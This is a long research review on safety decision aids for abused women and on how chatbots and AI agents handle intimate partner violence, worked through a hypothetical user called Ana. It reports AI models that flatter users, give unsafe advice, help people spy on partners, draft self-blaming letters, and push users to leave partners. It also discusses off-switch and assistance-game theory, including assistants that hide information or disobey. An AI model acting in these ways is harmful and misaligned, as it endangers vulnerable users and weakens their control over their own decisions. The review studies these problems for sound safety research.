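The American trial, IRIS, randomly assigned 720 abused women to the decision aid or to a website with ordinary safety information. *The Longitudinal Impact of an Internet Safety Decision Aid for Abused Women* (2017) reports that decisional conflict fell further with the aid after one use, but the difference was barely statistically significant and had disappeared by six months. The share of safety measures that women found helpful rose by 12% with the aid and 9% with the ordinary website. After a year, 63% of the women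 with the aid had left the abuser, compared with 53% of the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in violence, depression or post-traumatic stress.

More women left but violence did not fall further, perhaps because there were too few extra departures to change the average much. Across both groups, psychological abuse fell by 11.69 points among women who left and by 7.5 among those who stayed. Even if leaving caused that whole difference of about 4.2 points, ten extra departures per 100 women would lower a group's average by only 0.4 points, which would be easy to miss in a trial of this size. Leaving may also have caused less of the difference, because the women who left were in greater danger at the start and their scores had further to fall.

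The isafe trial recruited 412 women in New Zealand, entirely online. At the start, 51% were unsure about the future of their relationship, and the rest were almost evenly split between planning to stay and planning to leave. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Safety Decision Aid* (Koziol-McLain, Vandal and colleagues, 2018) found no significant effect on violence or depression in the whole sample. Among the 113 Māori women, however, scores on a 46-item violence scale after a year were 12.4 points lower with the aid, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 23.4. The other women showed no sign of a benefit.

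The researchers had planned to look at Māori women separately, which makes the result more credible than one found by searching through many groups. But they also compared women with and without children, measured two main outcomes and did not adjust for the number of tests. Judging by the published margins of error, the gap between Māori and other women is barely statistically significant.

Koziol-McLain and colleagues suggest that the aid may have alerted Māori women to danger that generations of violence had made seem normal. It may also have offered help without the discrimination that many Māori face in health and social services. The trial tested neither explanation, and repeating it with more Māori women would be more useful than speculating further.

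I-DECIDE did no better than a simple website that took five minutes to read. *An online healthy relationship tool and safety decision aid* (Hegarty, Tarzia and colleagues, 2019) compared the two among 422 Australian women. Depression and fear of the partner fell by similar amounts in both groups. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with problems, was slightly higher after a year among women who had seen the simple website. Hegarty and colleagues suggest that I-DECIDE, which took 30 to 60 minutes, may have been too complicated or raised false hopes of a better relationship. They also question how useful lower decisional conflict is to women.

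*Longitudinal impacts of an online safety and health intervention* (Ford-Gilboe, Varcoe and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 462 women in Canada received either iCAN or a short version without the sliders, the danger score or a personal plan. Both groups improved to a similar degree on nearly every measure, including decisional conflict. Women with the full version found it more helpful for working out which risks and benefits mattered to them, which is close to the sliders' purpose, but it did not lead to better health than the short version.

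One iCAN result bears directly on someone in Ana's position on Thursday. Women living apart from their partner had less post-traumatic stress and felt less controlled with the full version than with the short one, but women living with their partner did better on both measures with the short one. Only 126 women were living with their partner, and the trial was too small to test such differences properly. The difference may arise because a detailed picture of the danger is more distressing to a woman who has to live with it.

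Sabri and colleagues report that, in the myPlan trial with American college women, those who used the app took up more helpful safety strategies than women who received ordinary safety information. They also had a lower risk of suicide and experienced less reproductive coercion (pressure or interference over contraception or pregnancy). The trial's plan, *A safety app to respond to dating violence for college women* (Glass, Clough and colleagues, 2015), set out the theory that lower decisional conflict leads women to take more safety measures, which then reduces violence. IRIS found modest support for the first two parts of that chain but none for the last. In a Kenyan trial of an adapted myPlan, summarised in *Information and communications technology use*, women with the app rated their safety strategies as more helpful after three months, but violence fell in both groups.

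More recent trials have mostly tested other kinds of help. *Effectiveness of the SAFE eHealth Intervention for Women Experiencing Intimate Partner Violence* concerns a Dutch website that offers information and a chat. *Video Consultations and Safety App Targeting Pregnant Women* describes a Danish and Spanish study that combined a version of myPlan with up to six sessions with a counsellor. In *An online intervention targeting intimate partner violence in perinatal women*, Johnson, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested a 40-minute online session of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. None of these studies isolates the effect of weighing priorities, and neither do the earlier trials, because they compared whole websites.

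*Technology‐based and digital interventions for intimate partner violence* (Emezue, Chase and colleagues, 2022) combined 17 trials of many kinds of digital help, with 4,590 women. The trials showed small reductions in depression and anxiety in the first three months and in physical violence in the first six, but these effects then faded. The main evidence for the decision aids is therefore that women find them useful. In isafe, 91% of the women asked said the site had given them useful information, but this figure includes women who saw only the standard website.

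Women whose partners monitor them closely were probably missing from much of this research, because the isafe, I-DECIDE and iCAN trials accepted only women with safe access to a computer.

### Is it a success if more women leave?

Some researchers treat leaving as a good result in itself. The review *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, for instance, has a section on empowerment that reports how many women left their partners. This view can be reasonable, since leaving takes money, planning and nerve, and the aid may help a woman who has wanted to leave for years finally do it.

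But the aids include questions about what matters to each woman and plans for staying, so helping a woman stay more safely should count as a success too. We can't tell from the percentages whether the ten extra women per 100 who left in IRIS had long wanted to go, or had wanted to stay but felt pressure from the website to leave.

Comparing what women did with what they had planned would help only for women who had a plan, and half of the women in isafe were unsure. The comparison would also treat a woman's first answer as correct, even if she had good reason to change her mind. Asking her a year later whether she is glad of her decision avoids that problem, but the aid may have influenced what she is glad about.

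Violence is a better main outcome for trials than leaving. Nearly all women want the abuse to stop, whether they want to stay or go, so a fall in violence is a benefit whichever they choose. Apart from the result for Māori women, the aids have shown little effect on violence so far. Trials should still record who leaves, whether each woman felt free to decide, and whether she could carry out her decision.

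### Does a danger score steer the answer?

In isafe, a woman sets her priorities before seeing her danger score and can revise them afterward, while in myPlan she sees the score first. The order could matter because the score may change how she sets them. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% chance that her partner will seriously injure her this year, and rates her feelings for him as twice as important as safety. The program then tells her that she is in severe danger. She now thinks the chance is 10%, and moves the slider to favor safety.

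Her forecast has changed, but she may care about her partner and about injury as much as before. The slider mixes her forecast with how much she cares. If the score is roughly right, it has helped her apply her own values to better information, which is what a decision aid is for. Hiding the score to protect her first answer would then leave her to decide based on a mistaken belief.

Still, a score can push people further than the evidence justifies. The Danger Assessment does not compare the risk of staying with the risk of leaving. A woman who sees "extreme danger" may take it as advice to go, though leaving can be more dangerous in the short term. The label also sounds more certain than the instrument is. One woman in the iCAN trial wrote that she was surprised to be in the highest category and that the abuse was much worse than she had been able to explain. She may have been right, but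 someone who already doubts her own judgement might accept a wrong score just as readily.

I-DECIDE's designers worked with domestic violence services on messages that would convey danger without frightening women. The message for the highest risk reads "It's critical that you talk to someone you can trust", and gives the numbers of a counselling line and the emergency services. It does not tell the woman to leave. However, women at high risk receive an emergency safety plan before the actions that fit their priorities, even if they ranked safety last. This mild steering is easy to defend because an emergency plan rules out none of their options.

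The questions can also affect how women see their situation. According to Tarzia and colleagues, 11.5% of the women in I-DECIDE said that questions on the website made them feel their relationship problems were their own fault, although 93.5% were glad to be taking part.

A simple experiment could measure how much a danger score affects the priorities women set. Researchers could show the score to a random half of the women before they set their priorities and to the rest afterwards, then compare the two groups' initial weights. They could also ask women to weigh their feelings against a stated risk, such as a one in ten chance of serious injury within a year. Because the question fixes the risk, a difference between the groups' answers would mean that the score changed how much weight women gave to safety, not only their estimates of the danger.

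## How do current AI systems respond to people in this position?

Specialists could check every question and safety message in the decision aids before any woman saw them. A general chatbot writes a new answer each time, so researchers can only test samples of its output.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on questions about partners who use phones, accounts or trackers to watch, harass or control someone. The questions came from published research and posts on Reddit and Quora. Two of the chatbots were general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, are made for people with violent partners, and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

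Two researchers compared 268 chatbot answers with guidance from organisations such as the National Network to End Domestic Violence. They found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The specialised chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, did no better overall than the general models, perhaps because they run on the same technology (Ruth on Claude, Aimee on GPT). The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

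Unsafe answers often left out a warning. The most common omission, recorded 88 times, was advice not to alert the partner while collecting evidence. The next, recorded 80 times, was a warning that he might react badly to changes. Changing a password, removing spyware or moving to a separate phone plan can show a controlling partner that he is losing access, and he may then become more violent or delete the evidence. Some advice was useless, such as the 21 cases in which a chatbot recommended a VPN against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN hides a user's internet address but doesn't stop any of these problems.

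Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. Their ratings didn't differ detectably between answers the researchers considered perfect and those the researchers considered flawed, although only 22 of the answers compared were perfect. Participants raised the danger of a partner's reaction 72 times. One said that getting her own phone plan would be hard while her spouse paid the bill, and could start an argument about why she wanted one.

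The researchers had instructed the general models to put the safety of abuse victims first, which made the test more generous to them. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, the answers had often neglected safety. Scoring only the first answer made the test stricter, since a real user can ask a follow-up question.

All four chatbots also gave some help to people who seemed to want to spy on a partner. Ruth and Aimee answered about two thirds of these people's questions. This matters for Ana because her partner could pick up her phone and ask her agent questions himself.

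### An apology written on request

*Same violence, different answer* tests whether an AI takes a stated wish at face value when control may have shaped it. In its script, a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location asks the AI to write him an apology in which she blames herself. In June and July 2026, the researchers sent eight versions of this request in nine languages to seven models, seven times each, and collected 3,528 replies.

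GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models varied widely, as these four languages show:

| Share of replies that declined to write the letter | English | Spanish | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 96% | 79% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 91% | 73% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 43% | 27% | 2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66% | 5% | 34% | 25% |
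| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 18% | 2% | 0% |

A shortage of training text does not explain the pattern. Models have far more Chinese text to learn from than Hebrew, yet the five models declined about as often in Hebrew as in English and least often in Chinese.

Two thirds of the letters the models wrote came in replies that also called the boyfriend's behaviour controlling or manipulative. In one reply, Gemini explained that his argument was manipulation, but in the letter it drafted, the only part he would see, she agreed to share her location.

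The five models' responses also varied with the boyfriend's excuse, although his demand was always the same. They declined 67% of the time when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but 45% of the time when he said only that he loved her, or that a former girlfriend had cheated on him. A man who presents himself as the injured party may therefore be harder for these models to recognise as controlling.

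It is debatable whether declining is the right response. The researchers argue that an advocate would help the woman think about the request and leave the decision to her. But a woman whose partner is waiting for an apology could be in more danger without one, and the researchers did not consult survivors. They also count asking her to think it over and writing a different letter that keeps her boundary as declining, though both would have quite different effects from a flat refusal.

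They therefore also scored each reply on whether it named the controlling behavior, told her she was not to blame and treated the decision as hers. Claude Haiku did all three every time. Llama declined 82% of the requests across all languages but averaged fewer than one of the three, which means many women would have received a refusal and little else.

Ana's message on Thursday, "Tell him I'm coming home", has far fewer warning signs than the apology letter. It contains no self-blame and no demand from her partner. A model that handled the apology letter perfectly might still send Ana's message at once if it did not connect the message with what she wrote on Monday.

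### Does gender change the answer?

An AI may also miss abuse because the people involved do not fit the usual picture. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 Reddit posts about relationships and rewrote each one so that it appeared with every combination of male and female partners. They then asked four models whether the post described partner violence. The percentages show how often each model answered yes for couples of a man and a woman:

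| | GPT | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female victim, male partner | 16.2% | 19.7% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Male victim, female partner | 12.2% | 16.4% | 31.5% | 30.6% |

GPT and Grok identified violence less often when the abusive partner was a woman, regardless of the victim's gender. Llama's answers hardly differed between the two rows, but it judged less often that a woman meant to exert power and control over a man (21.7%) than the reverse (31.9%).

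Nobody had established which posts described violence, so we can't tell whether the models missed abuse of men or overreported abuse of women. Swapping the genders can also change what a story means; for example, blocking a doorway is more threatening when a much bigger person does it. But the task was to detect abuse, not to rate how dangerous it was, and a difference in size is a poor reason to classify a post about insults or money differently.

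The results also have technical problems. The paper labels its GPT model two different ways, and its figures for Gemini are identical for male and female same-sex couples on every measure, which looks like a copying error. The difference between models is clearer than the difference between genders. Gemini and Llama were about twice as likely as GPT to classify the same post as violence.

### Agreeing too readily

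Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

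Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a model that endorsed their behaviour and half to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing model scored about one point higher on believing they were in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again.

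The second model disapproved of what participants had done, and no group talked to a neutral one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. In a separate experiment, participants read advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Telling Ana that she is talking to a machine would probably not protect her from its flattery.

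Sycophancy seems especially common in advice about relationships. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Users also challenged Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users challenged it and in 9% of those where they didn't.

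Anthropic used these patterns to train newer models. It then gave those models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and asked them to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that the two models also differed in many other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole reduction.

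### Endorsing a return and urging a break

An AI that agrees too readily could make either of two opposite mistakes with Ana. It might tell her on Thursday that going home is a good idea because she plainly wants to go, or tell her on Monday to end the relationship because she was angry and frightened, although it knew only her side. If it did both, it would be repeating whichever feeling she brought to it, without a consistent view of her situation.

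Both kinds of bad advice occur in real conversations, though researchers have mostly described the second. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic tools to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, moral judgements that were not their own, or actions that did not fit their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to do so, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users "you must leave" or "block them". Some users ended relationships because of these verdicts.

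Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Training a model on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

Training an AI to resist one-sided stories only partly solves the problem, because a victim's story is nearly always one-sided. If Ana says her partner will hurt her, an AI that answers "I've only heard your side" may sound like everyone else who has doubted her. Her fear is imperfect evidence of danger, but the AI can take it seriously without judging her partner's character.

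Encouraging people to reconcile is not always right either. Cheng and colleagues reasonably counted a greater willingness to apologise as a good result, since they had chosen fairly minor conflicts in which the participant might well be at fault. But in the location-sharing script, the controlling partner wants the apology, so encouraging it would do harm.

The studies seem to apply conflicting standards to what an AI should say. A reply to the location-sharing request earned credit for naming control only if it said without hedging that the boyfriend's conduct was controlling, coercive or manipulative. Sharma and colleagues treat confident labels such as "manipulative" and "abusive" as a warning sign when the AI does not also help users work out their own values. A reply such as "He is an abuser and you must leave" could therefore score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

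An AI can meet both standards by judging the conduct and leaving the decision to the user. It could say, "Making you share your location to prove that you love him is controlling. What would you like to do about it?" This is harder when someone may be in immediate danger, because an open question could sound as though nothing urgent were happening.

### Messages that people regretted

Sharma and colleagues also found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and were then upset about it. The recipients included romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Users said things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to rejection, blocked numbers or worse arguments.

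About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values. This probably understates the problem, since it counts only people who went back to the same conversation and said so. Someone who sent a message and regretted it a month later would not be counted.

We also don't know how many people sent a message that Claude had written and were glad they did. And regret doesn't prove that the message was wrong. If Ana told her partner that she needed a week away and he replied with abuse, she might wish she had said nothing, even though the message expressed exactly what she wanted.

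The cases show that a message can be well written and still not sound like the person who sends it. Ana's partner may notice this, and if he suspects that someone is helping her write, she could be in more danger.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) discusses a question close to Ana's: "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" OpenAI says that ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer, an approach it describes as "guiding—not deciding". It said in August 2025 that new behaviour for such decisions would arrive soon. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable.

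OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI summarised one of the Spec's principles as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them towards a hidden aim. The wording may have changed since, because OpenAI does not announce every new version in a blog post.

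*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes at length the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to the news site Storyboard18, Claude is asked to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Anthropic adds in its study of personal guidance that, under the constitution, good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy.

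OpenAI and Anthropic agree that users should make their own decisions. In its example, OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to answer the question for the user, while Anthropic, in its phrase about flourishing, asks Claude to consider what is good for someone over a longer period. Claude might therefore mention Monday's fear when Ana asks only for a message on Thursday. Anthropic's approach also gives Claude more room to replace her judgement with its own.

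Neither principle settles how an agent should handle Thursday's request. "Guiding—not deciding" fits a conversation better than an instruction, and Ana has already decided to go home and is asking only for a message to be sent. An agent that sends it defers to her latest decision, while one that first asks about Monday may pressure her or expose her fear.

### From advice to action

Several of the models in these studies are now old. Prakash and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, according to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which the location-sharing study used to help search the literature.

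The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what Ana would get today. Newer models may give better safety warnings, and the halved rate of sycophancy in Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can improve such behaviour when they measure it. But in the summer of 2026, some recent models still wrote the apology letter almost every time in some languages.

A more lasting limitation is that these studies tested only what models say. None let a model send a message, cancel a booking or move money. The apology letter comes closest, but the woman would still have to send it herself. Copying a message into another app gives a person a moment to read it and think "that isn't me". If an agent can send the message directly, the person loses that moment unless the developer builds it in.

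A system can also give good advice and still act badly. The Gemini reply that recognised the manipulation but drafted the letter anyway would have scored well on a test of its advice alone. An agent could warn Ana about her partner and, in the same reply, send him her address because she had asked it to share her plans.

A test for agents could use an invented person and a simulated inbox, calendar and bank account. The agent would receive a request like Monday's, then one like Thursday's. Researchers would leave out Monday's request in some runs and add a sign that the partner was using the phone in others. They could record whether the agent sent the message, whether it cancelled the room without being asked, and whether any question it asked would have revealed her fear to him.

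## When should an AI act, ask or wait?

To score such a test, researchers would first have to decide what the agent should have done. Theorists who study AI systems that defer to people have a partial answer. When an agent is unsure what its principal wants, and the principal knows, the agent can usually do better by letting the principal decide.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, even if nobody programmed it to.

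### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one decision. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Ana's agent could face a similar choice. Suppose that on Monday she also wrote that her family should know, but didn't ask the agent to tell them. Telling them can't be undone. It is worth 10 if she wants them told, because her mother would take her in, and −20 if she doesn't, because her mother would confront her partner. The agent estimates a 0.7 chance that she wants them told. These numbers and all later ones about Ana are invented.

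Telling the family without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks first and Ana's answer is always right, it tells the family only when she wants it to, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If a person always picks what is better for them, deferring to them is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out to be good or bad for them. Deferring helps because the person's decision depends on what they want. A robot would gain nothing by waiting to see whether lightning switched it off, because lightning doesn't depend on what the person wants. Ana's agent likewise gains nothing by deferring to an answer unconnected to her wishes, which her partner's answer may be.

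The proof requires Ana to know what she wants and to choose accordingly. Asking her must have no downside, the decision must come up only once, and she must know everything relevant that the agent knows. Her answer must also be the agent's only way to learn more. Otherwise the agent might do better to gather other evidence and then decide without her.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. An agent in an assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and is uncertain about which one. If Ana is truly torn, she may have no settled preference for the agent's 0.7 to describe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing incomplete preferences in these games. An agent designed that way could accept "I don't know" as an accurate answer instead of asking Ana until she chose.

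### When the principal makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody should give the toddler an off switch. In their model, an agent has less reason to defer when the person's choices are a less reliable guide to what is good for them, and more reason when the agent is less sure what that is. They assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Coercion reverses this pattern, because Ana's partner is most likely to interfere with the answers that matter most to him.

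*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's preferences from all their orders and acts on its best estimate. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the second robot does better on average. The more mistakes the person makes, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn their preferences.

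That could support overruling Ana only if the robot has a complete list of the things people care about. In simulations, a robot whose list left some out disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra items on its list was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

Suppose Ana's agent assumes she cares only about safety and independence, and the rented room offers more of both than home does. The room will rank above home however the agent weighs safety against independence, so the agent will treat her wish to return as a mistake no matter how often she repeats it. If the agent also counts being with her partner among the things she cares about, her wish makes sense.

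Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period and note how often it can explain an order using the things on its list. If it often cannot, the list is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should "err on the side of obedience" for now. But their robot takes orders from someone whose preferences never change, so their advice doesn't determine which of Ana's two instructions to obey.

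A mistaken agent can also be hard to correct. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI decides they are embarrassed by their plain taste. An agent convinced that Ana's attachment is only a product of abuse could explain away "I miss him" in the same way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that designers should want a system to accept redirection even if its code contains errors.

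### When each knows something the other does not

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

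| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should agree only when the computer runs the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an AI that wants exactly what the person wants can have a reason not to ask.

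Garber and colleagues also prove that the person can safely make every decision if the AI can first tell them everything it has observed. But smaller improvements in communication can make the AI defer less. In some of their examples, this happens when the person learns more or when the AI can send more messages.

Ana knows whether her partner is sitting beside her and what he has threatened. Her agent may have a record that someone opened her account from his laptop on Wednesday. In theory, the safest approach is for the agent to tell her and let her decide. But if it sends the warning to that account, her partner can read it too, and Ana and the agent may have no private way to talk.

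Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant may have a reason to hide information from the person it serves. It could learn their preferences by watching what they choose without the information, though this is unnecessary if they can state their preferences. Also, some people make more mistakes when they have all the facts. An assistant could use this second reason to justify hiding her partner's apology from Ana so that she would not waver, but it would then be controlling whom she hears from.

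### Acting, asking and preparing

Questions also have a downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug and is so annoying that it is practically useless. Suppose being asked a question has a value of −1 for Ana. If her answers were always right, the agent should still ask about telling her family whenever the chance that she would object was above 5%, because 0.05 × 20 = 1.

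Now suppose her answer is right 90% of the time. If the agent asks and does what she says, the value is

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 4.7

If her partner may read or dictate the answer, it might be right only 60% of the time, and the value falls to

0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 0.8

The agent could also prepare without telling anyone, by drafting a message to Ana's mother and reserving a refundable train ticket, and keeping both where Ana's partner cannot see them. Suppose this is worth 6 if Ana wants her family to know and −1 if she doesn't. Its average value is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.9, and it doesn't depend on Ana answering a question.

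| | Answer right 90% of the time | Answer right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her family now | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Prepare privately | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best if the answer is right more than about 84% of the time. Below that, preparing is best.

The agent could also prepare on Thursday and ask on Friday, when Ana is at work and her answer is 90% reliable. If the delay does no harm and the preparations add no value once her family knows, this plan is worth about 4.8, slightly more than asking alone. Waiting is less attractive if her options may disappear in the meantime.

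The value of asking depends on which answers are likely to be wrong, as well as how often they are wrong. A partner who wants Ana isolated would dictate "no" if an agent asked whether to tell her family. If he does so half the time and she otherwise answers correctly, the answer is right only 65% of the time, but asking is still worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. An agent can trust an answer more when it goes against the partner's interests. He wants to hear "I'm coming home", so that answer needs more checking than "tell my mother".

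Asking can cause harm. If there is a 10% chance that Ana's partner sees the question and reacts in a way that harms her by 20 points, the value of asking falls by another 2 points. Asking is then worth only 2.7 points, less than preparing, even if the answer is 90% reliable. Preparing carries the same kind of risk, because he might notice the ticket on a bank statement, and he would still know about it after the railway refunded it. A 10% chance that he notices would reduce the value of preparing to 1.9 points, and a 20% chance would make it slightly worse than doing nothing.

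In this example, Ana's fear justifies preparing, because that does little harm if she turns out not to want it. It doesn't justify telling her family. Her attachment is a reason to keep contact possible. If she asks for a break from her partner's messages, the agent can mute him instead of blocking him, so she can still read what he sent and he is less likely to notice. If the agent told him she was never coming back, it would take away an option she may want on Thursday.

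### Asking on a phone that someone else may read

The agent needs some idea of who is giving an instruction before it does anything irreversible. *Chat Best Practices*, a guide for people who support survivors online, warns that someone could easily pretend to be a survivor in a chat. Ana and her agent could agree on a phrase that nobody else knows, to show that she is the one writing. It wouldn't show whether she is alone, so they might agree on another that means her partner is there. He could force her to reveal either one. The agent should give her an emergency number without asking for a phrase.

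The best time to arrange this is when Ana first asks for help. NNEDV's *Safe Contact Methods* tells support programmes to contact survivors only in ways they have specifically said are safe. Survivors can also choose to make contact themselves. Because safety can change, the guide advises checking again regularly, or even every time. *Phone Communication With Survivors Best Practices* also recommends letting the survivor decide when to talk. On Monday the agent could have asked, "Is it all right to mention this here later? If not, when and where?"

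A different app on the same phone may not be a separate channel. Prakash and colleagues list 28 means of technological abuse, including screen recorders, keyloggers, shared cloud accounts and tools that recover backups. A computer at work or a friend's phone may be safer. *Email Best Practices* (2018) advises staff who answer a survivor's email to delete the earlier messages from their reply, so that anyone who intercepts it won't see the request for help. Ana's agent should be equally careful with notifications and summaries. On Thursday it could ask, "Do you want to check the wording before I send this?" This question gives her a chance to reconsider without mentioning Monday.

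The agent should ask Ana again when her circumstances are different, for example once at the room and once after a day at work. Ana should help choose the times, because the timing of a question can decide the answer. The agent should keep both answers and not stop asking when it gets the one it prefers. Ana should also be able to tell it not to ask again.

The agent should also record both of Ana's wishes. Its note should say that she wants to go home, but also that she was afraid and made a request on Monday, and that her message on Thursday mentioned neither. That way, the later message doesn't replace the earlier one. But her partner could learn a great deal from the note, so Ana should decide whether the agent keeps it, where, and for how long.

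*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also suggests letting people answer "wait". In a game with many rounds, a robot that has been told to switch off may ignore the order because it could still do something useful later. In the essay's example, adding this third answer removes the problem because the person can reject one proposal without ending everything. If Ana can answer only yes or no, her "no" to telling her family could mean "not yet" or "drop all of this".

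If the agent refuses an instruction from Ana, it should say so and explain how she can carry it out herself. It may have to wait for a safe channel to give its full reason. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine should sometimes disobey, but point out that machines also make mistakes, so people should sometimes be able to reject the refusal. The agent should never pretend to have complied. If it falsely told Ana it had sent her message, she might walk into the flat to find her partner angry that he had heard nothing.

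### When someone's life is in danger

Suppose Ana writes, "He has a knife, he's at the door", and then stops answering. The case for calling the emergency services is strong because death is irreversible, she may be unable to reply, and her silence is not a refusal. Waiting for permission is meant to protect her choices, but she may not be able to make any now.

There are also reasons for caution. The message might describe something that happened last week. The sound of a siren could make a violent man more dangerous, and where arrest is mandatory, the call could lead to a prosecution that Ana cannot stop. Some people also have good reason to fear the police. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey in which most white transgender and gender non-conforming survivors who feared police involvement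 were afraid of being arrested themselves.

Suppose a call does 1,000 units of good when Ana's life is in danger and 50 units of harm when it is not. By a simple calculation, the agent should call whenever the chance of mortal danger is above 50 / 1,050, or about 5%. But if it called every time the chance was just above that, about 20 calls in 21 would be unnecessary. Ana might then stop telling it when she was afraid, a loss the calculation leaves out.

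A narrow exception seems better. The agent should call when someone describes a serious attack that is happening or about to happen and it cannot quickly and safely get an answer. Because fear is an imperfect predictor of danger, "I'm scared of him" should prompt an offer of help but not, by itself, a call. Ana and the agent could agree on the details beforehand, such as what to do if she sends a certain word and then goes quiet.

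### Children, and duties to report

Following Ana's wishes is harder to defend when someone else bears the risk. Suppose she has a six-year-old son and writes that her partner has been locking him in a cupboard. Her authority over her own life lets her accept danger for herself, but not for him. He also can't ask the agent for help.

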